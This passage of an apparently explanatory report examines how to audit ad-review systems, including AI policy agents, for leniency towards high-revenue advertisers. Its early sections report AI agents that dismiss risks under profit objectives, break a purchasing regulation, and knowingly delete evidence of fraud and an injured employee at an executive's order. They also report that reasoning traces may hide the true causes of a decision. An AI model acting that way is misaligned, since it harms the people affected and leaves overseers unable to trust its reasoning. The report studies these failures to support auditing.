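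The models differed greatly. OpenAI's o4-mini shifted by 20.7 points and xAI's Grok 3 Mini by more than 15, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 hardly shifted. With only eight models, the average depends heavily on So's choice of models. In one of five statistical checks, a test that allowed for these differences, the result fell just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.060).

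A follow-up with four models and 3,240 trials dropped the warning about needless escalation and varied only the objective. A profit objective raised dismissals by 8.3 points, and growth and efficiency objectives each raised them by 9.7 points. A safety objective had no detectable effect (0.6 points). According to So, the direction of the objective drives the shift.

That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the results support. "Sound business judgment" raised dismissals by 7.2 points without plainly asking for profit, and the safety objective didn't make the models more cautious than having no objective. Each estimate rests on 360 trials and is uncertain by roughly 7 points either way. Many broad business goals may make a model more lenient, whether or not they mention money.

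### What the models wrote before deciding

Before answering, all eight models write out reasoning traces, which So classified using another language model. In over 99% of traces, the models acknowledged the risk, with or without the profit objective. But the objective changed how they used financial arguments. Without it, the models gave profit as a reason to escalate in 56.0% of traces, for example because a lawsuit would cost more than an investigation. With it, that share fell to 46.1%, while the share in which they used profit to dismiss the risk rose from 24.2% to 36.1%.

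So compares this to motivated reasoning in people, who can find arguments for a conclusion they already favour. But a trace is an unreliable record of how a model reached its decision. Liu and colleagues found that models rewarded for the correct label began to write justifications to fit it. In a typical run, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. An auditor can treat a trace that cites an advertiser's spending as useful evidence, but can't rule out the influence of money just because a trace doesn't mention it. So's main results don't depend on the traces. The effect was 6.8 points when the judges could see them and 6.7 when So hid them.

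More reasoning may also reduce the shift. In a small test with ten trials per combination, o4-mini's shift fell from about 20 points to 3 when So set the model to its highest reasoning effort. If larger tests confirm this, an operator that shortens an agent's reasoning to save money could make the agent easier to sway.

### From a cleaning company to ad review

The experiment tested a general profit objective and did not vary the revenue that the company earned from the party under review. This is the most important limit on what it can show about ad enforcement. To show leniency that tracks revenue, an experiment would have to find a bigger shift for advertisers who pay more.

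The models were also much weaker than the best available in late 2026, and each read a single document about a fictional company. A live agent might handle thousands of cases using account histories and tools.

The effect also disappeared when the danger was obvious. For example, every model escalated an immediate fire-safety violation, whatever its objective. This makes auditing harder, because leniency towards near-certain violators is the clearest sign of revenue's influence, but a profit objective may affect only doubtful cases. An audit therefore needs both near-certain and doubtful cases, and it has to hold the consequences of a mistake constant across the doubtful ones.

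### Agents that broke a rule or hid a crime

Two other experiments in 2026 included some newer models. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) gave twelve models the job of a company's purchasing assistant. The agent had to choose a supplier of toner cartridges, and its instructions mentioned an environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000. The cheapest supplier with the relevant certificate charged $5,200, and the cheapest without it charged $2,800. Compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best, across three wordings of the rule and four levels of enforcement, with 25 repeats of each combination.

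Telling a model that enforcement is weak could make it comply much less. Ten of the models always complied when the instructions said the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no fine. One of them, Gemini 3 Flash, complied only 34% of the time once the instructions mentioned an unlikely audit and a $2,400 fine. Meta's staff had similarly compared scam-ad revenue with likely fines. Putting such a comparison in a policy agent's instructions might weaken its enforcement.

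In another version, Okamoto and colleagues stated the regulation as a plain fact and added a board policy of putting cost first. Compliance fell to between 0% and 4% in five models, whatever the fine. Telling the agents to obey the law regardless of what users asked helped against pressure from employees, but it raised compliance by 76 points for Grok 4.1 Fast and only 7 for GLM 4.7 Flash. An operator can't assume that adding a sentence about following the rules will cancel out one about revenue.

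The agents mentioned the regulation in their stated reasoning for 96% of 6,743 violations. But two of the four most compliant models had the highest shares of violations where the reasoning didn't mention it, so a model that breaks fewer rules may still be harder to audit from its logs.

*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested a more extreme case. Sixteen models, run ten times each, monitored staff messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm. Their instructions made profitability the primary goal and told them to obey the chief executive. An employee found evidence of fraud and sent a message saying they were bleeding in the basement. The chief executive then asked the model to delete that employee's messages.

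The agents complied in 105 of the 160 runs, and in 85 of those they showed in writing that they understood they were hiding fraud or violence. Four models never deleted anything, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee every time. Rivasseau didn't run a version without the profit goal, so the experiment can't separate the goal's effect from that of the chief executive's order.

The studies also show that a good result on one task may not carry over to another. Gemini 2.5 Flash's behavior barely changed in the cleaning-company experiment, but it deleted the messages in all ten of its runs in Rivasseau's experiment. Newer models weren't reliably safer, since Gemini 3 Pro Preview deleted the messages in nine of ten runs. None of the three studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

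### Swapping the revenue field

An auditor can test a policy agent by giving it identical cases and changing only the revenue figure. For the binary options ad, one copy of the case file might list annual spending as $2,000 and the other as $2 million. The auditor runs each copy many times, because a language model can answer the same question differently, and compares the action, the severity rating and whether the agent refers the case to a person. All three comparisons are necessary because leniency can barely change one measure while greatly changing another. On the near-miss document in So's experiment, the profit objective raised dismissals by only 1.0 point but cut board escalations by 10.5.

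Okamoto and colleagues found that 25 repeats were too few to judge a model on a single combination. Detecting a shift of 7 points would take several hundred runs at each revenue level, spread over many cases.

An auditor can give the agent two copies of a case that differ only in how much the advertiser spends. If the agent is more lenient when the spending figure is higher, the figure caused the difference. But the agent might be acting from caution, because wrongly blocking a larger advertiser does more harm. To test for this, the auditor can keep spending the same and change who pays for it, so that the advertiser pays cash in one copy and uses free credit from the operator in the other. The business is the same size in both, but the operator loses much less revenue by blocking the ad bought with free credit.

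| Change between the two copies | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|
| Spending of $2,000 or $2 million | The agent responds to spending, for whatever reason |
| $2 million in cash or in free credit | The agent responds to the operator's income |
| No spending shown; unknown or famous brand | The agent responds to the brand name |
| No spending shown; few or many followers | The agent responds to popularity |

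The last two rows are necessary because deleting the revenue field may not remove the leniency. A model trained with a revenue penalty could have learned to recognise valuable accounts from their brand name, agency, country or follower count. But a difference between brands is weaker evidence than a difference between revenue figures, because a well-known brand is less likely to be running a binary options scam, so the agent may have good reason to doubt the violation. Comparing equally famous brands that spend very different amounts on the platform would reduce this problem.

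The auditor needs the operator's own instructions and tools as well as the model. *Case as Judge* (2026) points out that small changes in a policy's wording can change a model's decision about the same content. Under the prompt that Ahmed and colleagues published, a link is misleading only if the landing page is unrelated to what the ad promises. An ad offering 10% a week would pass this test if it led to a page making the same offer, although a separate fraud rule might catch it. An auditor who wrote a broader rule would be testing a different agent.

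Other parts of the system can also change the result. In the design by Ahmed and colleagues, one model summarises the ad and its landing page, and another judges only the summary. If the first model leaves out suspicious details for well-known brands, a test of the second model alone will miss the omission. An agent that can look up accounts could still find the spending figure after the auditor deletes it from the case file, so the auditor also has to change what the lookup tool returns. Because operators can replace the underlying model, as Meta did with Gemini, a test result may not hold after the next update.

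An auditor with access to the logs could replay real cases with altered revenue figures. Because the cases are realistic, the model is less likely to recognise a test and behave better than usual. The operator could run this test at any time, but outsiders seldom have a right to see the instructions or logs, so they must usually submit their own ads and compare the decisions.

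## Submitting matched test cases

In a matched-pair test of ad review, the auditor buys ads like any other customer, submits the same content twice with one feature changed, and compares the decisions. *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (Matias, Hounsel and Feamster, 2021) traces the method to the 1970s and credits its later spread to the sociologist Devah Pager, whose experiments with matched job applicants revealed racial discrimination by American employers. To study revenue, the auditor changes a feature related to the account's worth to the operator, such as its past spending.

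### Building the pairs

The auditor might submit the binary options ad from two advertising accounts, one that has spent $500 on the platform and one that has spent $50,000. The audience, budget, landing page and payment method should be the same for both. The ad should break a written rule so clearly that nobody can defend approving it as a matter of interpretation. Most of the scams that Singapore police reported to Meta would not meet this standard.

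The operator may update a classifier or run short of reviewers between the two submissions, which can spoil the comparison. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, ran paired ads at the same time and to the same audience, so that the time of day and competition from other advertisers affected both. They studied whether Facebook and LinkedIn showed similar job ads to different proportions of men and women, but the same precaution works for ad review. If one account has to go first, a coin toss should decide which. The operator may reject the later copy because it recognises a duplicate of an ad it has just rejected, and if the small account always went second, this would look like leniency towards the large one.

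The auditor records each decision, the reason given for it, how long it took and any later reversal. The reason matters because an ad can be rejected for something other than the violation being tested. In February 2025 the campaign group Ekō submitted ten ads with hateful messages aimed at German voters. Meta rejected five, but according to The Algemeiner's *X, Meta Approved Antisemitic and Anti-Muslim Ads Targeting German Voters Before Election*, it did so because they might count as political or social-issue ads, not because of the hate speech. An account with permission to run political ads might have had more of them approved. If only the larger account in a matched pair has such permission, that could explain a difference that looks like favouritism.

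Review is also inconsistent. Meta stopped accepting political ads in the EU in autumn 2025, but a pro-government group in Hungary kept submitting them. Krekó and Molnár, in *The Houdini Ads*, found that the group promoted one video in 30 nearly identical ads, of which Meta later classed 21 as political and nine as not. At those odds, two identical ads would receive different decisions 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so a single pair proves nothing. The auditor also needs control pairs, submitted from two equally small accounts, to learn how often decisions differ by chance.

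### Counting the pairs that disagree

Suppose the auditor submits 200 pairs of plain violations, with these invented results:

| | Small account's ad approved | Small account's ad rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Large account's ad approved** | 100 | 30 |
| **Large account's ad rejected** | 12 | 58 |

The large accounts got 130 ads through and the small ones 112. That is 65% against 56%, a gap of 9 points. The gap comes entirely from the 42 pairs in which the decisions differed, and McNemar's test uses only those. If account size made no difference, chance should split them about evenly, with 21 each way. The standard deviation of such a split is √42/2, or 3.24, so 30 is 2.8 standard deviations above what chance would predict. Squaring that number gives the usual form of the statistic:

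(30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 324 / 42 = 7.7.

Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 0.6% of the time (p ≈ 0.006). The result is still imprecise, since the data are consistent with a true gap of anywhere from about 3 to 15 points.

An auditor who ignored the pairing could miss the effect. Imana and colleagues used a test for two independent groups, which suited their study because they were comparing the audiences of two ads. For the totals here, 130 of 200 and 112 of 200, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.07, which most researchers would not call significant.

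With 200 pairs, the test will detect a true gap of 9 points roughly 80% of the time if the two decisions differ in about a fifth of pairs. Detecting a 5-point gap equally often would take about 650 pairs.

The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent, which they aren't if they share accounts. With one large account and one small one, the 200 pairs would only show that the operator treats those two accounts differently, perhaps because of an old complaint or a suspicious payment card. Using ten accounts of each size reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If results from the same pair of accounts have a correlation of only 0.05, the auditor has to divide the statistic by 1.95 (1 + 19 × 0.05), which lowers it to about 4 and raises p to about 0.05.

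### An audit that planted no violations

Matias and colleagues ran their audit in September and October 2018, before the US midterm elections. Facebook and Google had recently begun requiring identity checks for election ads, and Facebook also required them for ads about issues "of national importance". Seven volunteers posted 477 harmless ads that a reviewer might mistake for political ones. The ads promoted national parks, Veterans Day parades, and albums by musicians who shared a surname with a candidate. Before starting, the team simulated thousands of possible audits to choose a sample size. It also registered its analysis plan so that nobody could choose an analysis to suit the results.

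Facebook wrongly blocked 10 of 238 ads (4.2%), nine of which were for parks or parades. Google blocked none of 239. Matias and colleagues appealed two of Facebook's decisions and won both, which confirmed that those ads were allowed. Google might have been more accurate than Facebook, or it might have barely enforced its policy. The team could not tell which because they had submitted no ads that broke the rules.

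The team had good reasons for leaving such ads out. American law bars universities with charitable status from campaigning, real political ads might have influenced voters, and the volunteers could have lost their accounts. The team also worried that people would blame individual reviewers, who often have insecure jobs, for faults in the whole system.

An auditor can still detect leniency using harmless ads. An operator that demands more certainty before acting against large accounts will miss more of their violations, but it will block fewer of their innocent ads. An auditor could therefore submit legal ads that look suspicious, such as one for a course on spotting binary options scams, from both large and small accounts. These ads would probably get middling risk scores, where it is hard to tell caution from protecting revenue. The two are easier to tell apart with near-certain violations,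 but those are also the most dangerous ads to submit.

### Keeping planted ads from the public

Campaign groups usually limit the danger by withdrawing their ads after approval but before anyone sees them. Ekō did this in its German test, where Meta approved half of the ads within 12 hours and X approved all of them, according to heise online's *Before the election*. Global Witness did the same in October 2024 with eight ads containing election misinformation. TikTok approved four of them and Facebook approved one (Fortune, 2024).

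An auditor who withdraws an ad at approval can't measure later checks, a weakness that the companies' replies point to. TikTok's spokesman said the four ads had passed only the "first stage of moderation". Meta said of Ekō's test that its checks continue after an ad goes live, and that it had disabled the advertiser's page before learning of the research. If an operator treated everyone alike at the first review and favoured large accounts only when users complained, this test would find no difference.

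To measure the later checks, the auditor has to let the ads run. The landing page can explain the test and take no money or personal details. The auditor can also choose who sees the ads. Imana and colleagues used a feature on Facebook and LinkedIn that lets an advertiser upload a list of people to target. An auditor could upload a list of volunteers who had agreed to see scam ads. However, volunteers who know about the test may not complain as ordinary users would, so the auditor would need to have them report the ads on the same fixed schedule for both accounts.

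Some services allow tests that the public cannot see. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, sent more than 107,000 comments, many of them hateful, to live streams on Twitch that only the research team could watch. They had surveyed 43 large platforms and found only two, Twitch and Reddit, that met their requirements for a closed test with configurable moderation tools. Twitch still banned the team's chatbots repeatedly, and the researchers had to create 30 developer accounts to finish. If the operator closed small accounts sooner than large ones during a matched-pair test, the auditor would have to count the closures as results, because dropping the affected pairs would hide some of the leniency.

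An auditor can also ask the operator for permission. *From UI to Code* (2026) describes a study of ads inside mobile apps. Meta authorised the study through its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting faults. Authorisation removes much of the legal risk, but the operator then knows that a test is coming.

### Pornographic ads and identical posts

*Pay-to-Play*, published in January 2025 by the European non-profit AI Forensics, compared ads with ordinary posts on Meta's platforms. It identified 3,316 pornographic ads that Meta had approved over the previous year, with a combined reach of more than 8.2 million in the EU. Many promoted dubious sexual enhancement products or hook-up sites. The researchers then posted images from the ads through new, ordinary accounts, and Meta removed the images within minutes.

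The removals show that Meta had software that could recognise these images, so a lack of technology can't explain the approvals. AI Forensics concluded that Meta applied the software selectively and exempted paying advertisers from rules that other users had to follow. That may be true, but the experiment doesn't rule out several other explanations.

Ads and posts may go through separate review systems that perform very differently. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) cites YouTube's reported recall (the share of real violations caught) for automated moderation, which was 0.9996 for ads and only 0.0015 for users' content. The two figures may not be comparable, according to the paper. But if they are even roughly right, YouTube is much stricter with ads than with posts, the reverse of what AI Forensics found at Meta. An operator's systems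 can therefore treat ads and posts differently even if the operator has no wish to protect advertisers.

The advertisers may also have disguised their ads from the review system in ways the researchers' plain reposts did not. Meta's spokesperson, quoted in Kowatek's *Meta allowed pornographic ads that break its content moderation rules* (2025), blamed "bad actors" who constantly change their tactics, and said the company was removing the ads it had been told about. Finally, wrongly removing a new account's post harms almost nobody, so a careful operator might set a lower threshold for removing it than for removing a business's ad.

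AI Forensics reposted images from ads that had already passed review, which could make ad review look more lenient than post review even if the two were equally strict. Suppose each system catches 95% of pornographic images and misses the rest at random. If advertisers submitted 66,000 such ads, about 3,300 would get through, and Meta would then remove 95% of those images when someone reposted them. Real misses are not random, because classifiers often miss the same images, but the selection of images could still explain some of the difference AI Forensics found. An auditor could avoid this problem by submitting new images as ads and as posts on the same day.

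The researchers found the ads by searching for keywords, so 3,316 is a minimum, and it does not measure how many pornographic ads Meta blocked. The reposting was a small experiment with no reported error rate. The study is good evidence that Meta under-enforced its ban on pornographic ads, but much weaker evidence that revenue was the reason. The researchers did not compare large advertisers with small ones, so the study cannot show whether leniency rose with spending.

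### Reuters' get-rich-quick ads

Reuters' test in November 2025 addressed revenue more directly because it used accounts that Meta protects. Horwitz set up a flimsy website for an invented cryptocurrency business and approached three ad resellers in Vietnam, Hong Kong and Estonia. He gave his real name and told them he wanted to break Meta's rules. All three agreed, for a sign-up fee of $30 or less and a slightly higher commission than usual. Two of the accounts they supplied belonged to GatherOne and a unit of Cheetah Mobile, which are among Meta's top Chinese partners.

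Horwitz planned to spend about $300 on ads that asked viewers whether they wanted to make 10% a week. Meta began approving them within 20 minutes. The ads ran for a week and reached more than 20,000 people in the US, Europe, India and Brazil. They drew more than three dozen inquiries, including one from a man in North Carolina who had been up all night looking for work.

Lawyers cleared the wording and images of Horwitz's ads, and he told everyone who contacted him that he was a reporter and that such returns were too good to be true. He also turned down ten variants that Meta's AI tool had generated, some of which made false claims. But most of the 20,000 people who saw the ads never contacted him, so he never told them the offer wasn't real. A journalist can defend that for a few ads, but an audit with hundreds of pairs would need a better safeguard.

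The test is incomplete evidence of favouritism. Horwitz gave no figures for his early test of an ordinary account, in which Meta removed a flagged ad immediately, and didn't say whether the ad was the same. The agencies' protection also applies only after automated systems flag an ad, and an ad that went live within 20 minutes and ran without interruption may never have been flagged. If so, it might have run just as freely from an ordinary account.

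A matched version would be fairly cheap, since 20 agency accounts would cost no more than $600 to open at Reuters' prices. The auditor could submit the same ads on the same days from 20 ordinary accounts and compare how long each ad stayed up. The ads would have to be blatant enough for the classifier to flag most of them, since the protection only affects flagged ads.

### Imitating a valuable customer

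Outsiders can't cheaply imitate a customer worth millions. Matias and colleagues offered one dollar or pound a day for each ad, and they acknowledged that platforms might scrutinise ads differently when more money was involved. Imana and colleagues spent up to $50 per ad. By contrast, internal documents from July 2024 put the combined spending of Meta's two largest advertisers, the Chinese retailers Temu and Shein, at $17 million a day. (The documents did not identify either as a source of Meta's fraud problem.)

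A small difference in spending may not change any decisions, even at an operator that strongly favours its highest-spending customers. In the decision rule set out earlier, suppose that stopping a violation is worth $10,000 to the operator and a wrongful block costs it $2,000. An account worth $50 then has a threshold of 0.171, and one worth $500 has a threshold of 0.208. The operator would treat the two differently only if an ad's risk score fell between those thresholds, and a plain violation would score far higher. But an account worth $9,400 has a threshold of 0.95. An auditor who submitted plain violations from only the two smaller accounts would find no leniency and could wrongly clear the operator.

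One way around this is for a large company to let the auditor submit test ads from its own account, with its real spending history. Few companies would risk a suspension by submitting scams, so the auditor would probably have to use harmless ads that look suspicious, which have the weakness already described. The companies that agreed might also have unusually clean records, which would give the operator a legitimate reason to trust them. Submitting ads from the same company in months of high and low spending, in random order, would reduce this problem because the company's name and record stay nearly the same. But the operator may judge an account by its spending over several years, in which case a month of low spending would change little.

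Aged accounts can help separate the effect of spending from the effect of account age. Big spenders' accounts are usually old, and operators may reasonably trust an account that has behaved well for years. An auditor could keep some accounts open for a year with hardly any spending and others with steady spending, then submit the same ads from both. If only the spenders receive leniency, age can't be the reason. Twenty accounts spending $1,000 a month would cost $240,000 over the year, most of which would go to the operator, and each account would still be tiny by Meta's standards. Buying old accounts is cheaper, but consultants hired by Meta found that fake and stolen accounts were widespread in the Chinese market, so the auditor's money could go to people who stole the accounts.

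Agency accounts are the most promising option because a small payment gives the auditor the protection that Meta grants to partners who bring in large sums. They also help separate two possible reasons for leniency, revenue and caution about mistaken rejections. A newcomer with $300 to spend has no large staff or customer base for a mistaken rejection to hurt, so if Meta treats the newcomer's ad more leniently, the potential harm to that advertiser is a poor explanation. Meta could still reply that it can't see who is behind a shared account. The test would also measure the effect of agency status as a whole, including any trust the agency has earned, so it wouldn't prove that revenue was the reason for the protection.

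That trust is open to question. OECD's *Meta Platforms Hosted Thousands of AI 'Nudify' App Ads*, a July 2026 entry in a database of AI incidents, records that thousands of ads on Meta's platforms promoted apps that create fake nude images of real people, and that GatherOne placed most of them. Reuters had run its test ads through a GatherOne account eight months earlier. The entry doesn't give GatherOne's total number of ads, so it can't show whether the agency's violation rate was unusually high. After Reuters' inquiries, Meta deleted its public directory of partners and began reviewing the programme, so auditors may find these accounts harder to obtain.

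An official auditor could avoid most of the expense by having the operator enter a high spending figure in its records for some of the test accounts. Official reviews don't always include test ads, though. Under a settlement with the US Department of Justice over discrimination in housing ads, an outside firm checks Meta's compliance using data that Meta supplies. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) points out that the firm runs no test ads and so can do little to verify the data.

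## Public ad libraries and how operators can distort them

An ad library is a public, searchable record of the ads a platform has run. It lets an auditor study ads bought by real customers, including big spenders that a test account can't imitate. Meta opened its Ad Library in 2018, and Google and other competitors soon launched their own. Researchers and journalists have used these records to find large numbers of ads that break the rules, which is good evidence of under-enforcement. Libraries are much less useful for showing whether under-enforcement follows revenue, because they omit most financial information and operators can influence what a search returns.

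### What Meta's library records

Meta's library shows each ad's content, the page that ran it and the dates. It publishes other details depending on the ad's subject and where the ad ran.

| | Political and social-issue ads | Other ads shown in the EU or UK | Other ads shown only in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the ad stays in the library | Seven years | One year | Until it stops running |
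| Spending | A range | Not published | Not published |
| Audience | A range | People reached in the EU and UK | Not published |

The details for political ads come from *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022), and those for other ads come from the Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (September 2026). Scams usually count as ordinary commercial ads, so outsiders can't see how much Meta earned from them.

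EU law also requires Meta's ad library to name whoever paid for an ad. In 2025 the news site Indicator found payers listed as "ddd" and "111". An auditor can't use names like these to tell which ads belong to the same advertiser or to estimate how much Meta earns from that advertiser.

The library omits ads that Meta rejects before they run, and it doesn't show risk scores. If a scam ad stays up, the auditor can't tell whether Meta's classifier missed it or scored it 0.90 and Meta left it up because the threshold was 0.95.

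### Missed political ads on Facebook

To estimate a miss rate, an auditor has to find violations that the operator missed. Le Pochat and colleagues did this for Facebook's rule that advertisers must declare their political ads. From July 2020 to February 2021, they tried each day to copy every active ad from 215,030 pages that had run at least one political ad. They collected 33.8 million ads and checked each one again 14 days after it first appeared, to see whether Facebook had taken it down as an undeclared political ad.

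Facebook had done so for 72,678 ads. Three of the researchers examined a random sample of 300 such ads from the United States and judged that 55% were not political at all. If the same was true worldwide, Facebook had correctly caught about 32,487. To count the misses, the team picked out pages with a clear political purpose, which had to declare all their ads. These pages had run 116,963 ads that neither the advertiser nor Facebook had labelled as political. The miss rate was therefore

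116,963 / (116,963 + 32,487) = 78%.

The 78% miss rate covers only ads that had already passed Facebook's first review. Facebook said it had rejected about 3.3 million submissions aimed at the US before the election because the advertisers had not completed an identity check. Many of these may have been repeated attempts to submit the same ad. But if only a tenth were separate violations, adding them to the denominator would cut the miss rate to about 24%. The library has no data that would show how many were separate violations.

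Time to removal is easier to measure. Half of the ads that Facebook caught were active for less than two days, though 8% ran for more than a week. Facebook probably labelled another 49,263 ads only after they had finished running.

The researchers estimated that the 72,678 detected ads had brought in between $12.2 million and $20.7 million. They could not estimate revenue for the missed ads, because the library gives spending only for ads labelled as political. The revenue figures were therefore missing for the ads that an auditor of leniency would most want to study. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings* points out that those ads also disappear from the public archive.

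The records were least complete for the biggest advertisers, a problem for anyone comparing them with smaller ones. Facebook's website would load no more than 7,800 ads for an advertiser's page, even when it showed a total of over 50,000.

Facebook's detection of political ads also varied by country. On clearly political pages, it missed 0.85% of ads in the United States and up to 45% in other countries. American pages accounted for at least four-fifths of the political ad spending in the data, so Facebook's miss rate was lowest in the country where it earned the most from these ads. Political pressure at home and weaker software for other languages could easily explain this pattern, and these figures don't show how Facebook treated large and small advertisers within a country.

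### Adult ads on Twitter

Twitter, now X, had no ad library in 2022, so Vekaria, Shafiq and Zannettou built their own record of its ads for *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2024). They collected a random 1% of all tweets from July to December 2022 and identified 34,606 ads from a label showing which tool each account had used to post. Using a text classifier and manual checks, they found that about 38% of the ads were sexual, which Twitter's advertising rules prohibited. About 63% of the sexual ads were gone two weeks after collection.

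Because the sample was random, it gives a better estimate of how common violations were than a keyword search could. But some advertisers may have deleted their own ads, so Twitter's true removal rate could be lower than 63%. A delay in collection would instead make a platform look more lenient than it was. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, a 2026 study of ordinary tweets, could not observe removals in the roughly ten minutes between posting and collection.

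Twitter removed 24% of the violating ads in Arabic, 21% of those in Indonesian and only 2.8% of those in Japanese. Removals also fell mostly on advertisers with few followers, many of whom were probably using disposable spam accounts. About 44% of the advertisers who lost an ad had opened their accounts after the study began, compared with 20% of all advertisers. To show favouritism towards popular accounts, the researchers would have had to compare removal rates for similar violations by popular and unpopular accounts, and follower count is a poor measure of spending anyway.

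### Counts from 2026

Indicator has since counted ads for "nudify" services, which make fake nude images with AI. It found at least 11,336 on Meta's platforms between February 2026 and the publication of its report later that year. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them and took no action against the other 1,616. Meta replied that criminals were changing their tactics to avoid detection and that it would review the ads. That explanation is less convincing because at least 5,909 of the ads promoted websites or came from publishers that Indicator had already reported to the company.

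The 85.7% figure leaves out ads that Meta blocked before they ran and ads that Indicator never found, so it is not Meta's overall success rate. It also doesn't measure how long the removed ads had been running. An ad with no action against it may have finished its run months earlier, and users cannot report inactive ads.

The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, found 332 ads containing child sexual abuse imagery that had run on Facebook and Instagram in 2026. Meta had removed 183 of them (55%) by September 1. The group shared its findings the next day, and Meta removed the other 149 within hours. Meta did not respond to the group's request for comment. When Wired asked about the first 53 ads in August, Meta said that many predated new AI technology for blocking such ads at upload. The group found hundreds more that ran after that.

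The group had also reported 129 of the ads while they were active. Meta answered that 73 of them broke no rules and that it had already removed the other 56. In one case, it rejected a report about an ad identical to one it had taken down. For 113 of the 332 ads, the library's removal notice did not mention children until the group complained. An auditor who counted removals by stated reason before then would have missed about a third of the total.

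Both counts are minimums, because the investigators had to find the ads themselves, as AI Forensics did with pornographic ads. In December 2026 the European Commission reported far more, millions of deceptive ads with billions of views in the EU, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). Its preliminary finding was that Meta had broken EU law in its handling of scam ads. Meta "firmly" rejected the finding and said it had taken down 159 million ads in the past year. Nobody can calculate a miss rate from these two figures, because Meta's is worldwide and the Commission's covers only the EU.

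All of this evidence concerns under-enforcement, and none of it shows that Meta or Twitter was more lenient where more revenue was at stake. Katie Paul, who runs the Tech Transparency Project, told Indicator that Meta seems to let many nudify ads through because Chinese resellers bring it billions. Her group found child abuse ads from three of the resellers. But only a handful of the 332 ads named a reseller as the advertiser, and only about 40 of Indicator's 11,336 seemed to come from the large Chinese partner that the Tech Transparency Project had linked to thousands of nudify ads. Other ads might have come through resellers without naming them. To test Paul's explanation, an auditor would need to compare the share of violating ads that Meta missed from resellers with the share it missed from other advertisers.

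### Why long-lived ads look lucrative

In the reach figures available for the EU and UK, the ads with the most reach almost certainly stay up longest, whatever the operator's motives, because they have had more time to reach people. An auditor who finds this pattern therefore can't treat it alone as evidence of leniency. For example, the Tech Transparency Project reported one ad on the day it started, when it had reached four people in the EU. It reached another 330 over the next several days before Meta removed it. In a table of reach and survival, this would look like a popular ad that Meta had tolerated, when in fact the delay had allowed the ad to reach more people. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, published in 2025, likewise notes that prompt removal markedly reduces the spread of illegal content.

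Spending figures can mislead in the same way. Suppose 1,000 scam ads start on the same morning and each spends $100 a day. At the end of each day, the operator removes a random half of the ads that remain.

| Total spent before removal | Ads | Average time up |
|---|---|---|
| $100 or $200 | 750 | 1.3 days |
| $300 or more | 250 | About 4 days |

The "big spenders" last three times as long, even though the operator ignored revenue completely.

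To avoid this problem, an auditor could measure what each advertiser spent in the 90 days before its violating ad first ran, then compare how quickly the operator removed the ads of high and low spenders. Nothing that happens to the ad afterwards can change the earlier spending figure. However, only advertisers that the operator hasn't banned can build up a long record of spending, so the auditor should compare accounts of similar age.

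Using reach can also hide leniency. An ad that reaches more people is likely to draw more complaints, which may lead to faster removal. If an operator were slow to act on large advertisers' ads, the extra complaints could offset the delay and keep it from showing in the data.

Ads that finish on their own need separate treatment. Say an operator removes 20 of 100 violating ads on the first day, another 30 finish that night, and it removes 10 of the remaining 50 on the second day. It has removed 30% of the original ads, but at its rate of 20% of the available ads each day, it would have removed 36% within two days if all the ads had kept running (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). Large advertisers may run longer campaigns, which give the operator more time to catch their ads. The percentage of original ads removed would then make the operator look stricter with large advertisers than it is, a bias the daily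 rate avoids. However, the daily rate assumes that the ads that finished early were as likely to face removal as the rest, which is not true when a fraudster stops an ad just before the operator can act.

Outsiders can't apply the remedy properly to scams, because the library doesn't give advertisers' past spending and only the operator has those figures. Outsiders could estimate spending by adding up the reach of an advertiser's earlier ads in the EU and UK, but ad prices vary and many advertisers use several pages.

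### The clean-up in Japan

Operators can also change what auditors find. In 2024 Japanese regulators were angry about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta feared they would make it verify every advertiser's identity. According to internal documents that Horwitz reported, Meta's staff realised the regulators were searching the Ad Library as a "simple test" of how well the company was tackling scams.

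The staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find scam ads, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. They wrote that they aimed to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". They found fewer than 100 such ads in the last week of the effort, and none in the final four days. A prominent member of Japan's ruling party told a local news outlet that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the verification rule.

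Stone, Meta's spokesperson, denied that this was misleading. He said Meta had deleted the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, and that fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platform.

Stone is right that the deletions protected users. But if there were 10,000 scam ads in Japan and the regulators' usual searches found 500 of them, deleting those 500 would remove only 5% of the scam ads but all of the ones in the regulators' results. The regulators would have no way to see that the other 9,500 remained. Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at Meta, called the practice "regulatory theater".

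Meta added the method to a "general global playbook" for markets including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil, and built a list of keywords for each country to imitate what regulators might search for. It also changed the library to show only active ads by default, so past scams no longer appeared in searches unless the user changed the setting. Managers proposed removing keyword search, but Meta decided against it for fear of how regulators would react, and Stone said the company is not considering it.

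Another change affects measurements of how quickly Meta removes ads. Meta's systems began rechecking every ad that appeared in a new search, so an auditor's own search may trigger removals while similar ads that nobody searched for stay up. An auditor who searches for scams on Monday and finds most of them gone on Wednesday might therefore be wrong to conclude that Meta acts within two days.

The clean-up shows that Meta could make its overall enforcement look better than it was. Revenue was part of the motive, since Meta wanted to avoid the cost of verification, but the clean-up doesn't show that Meta favoured any advertiser for its spending.

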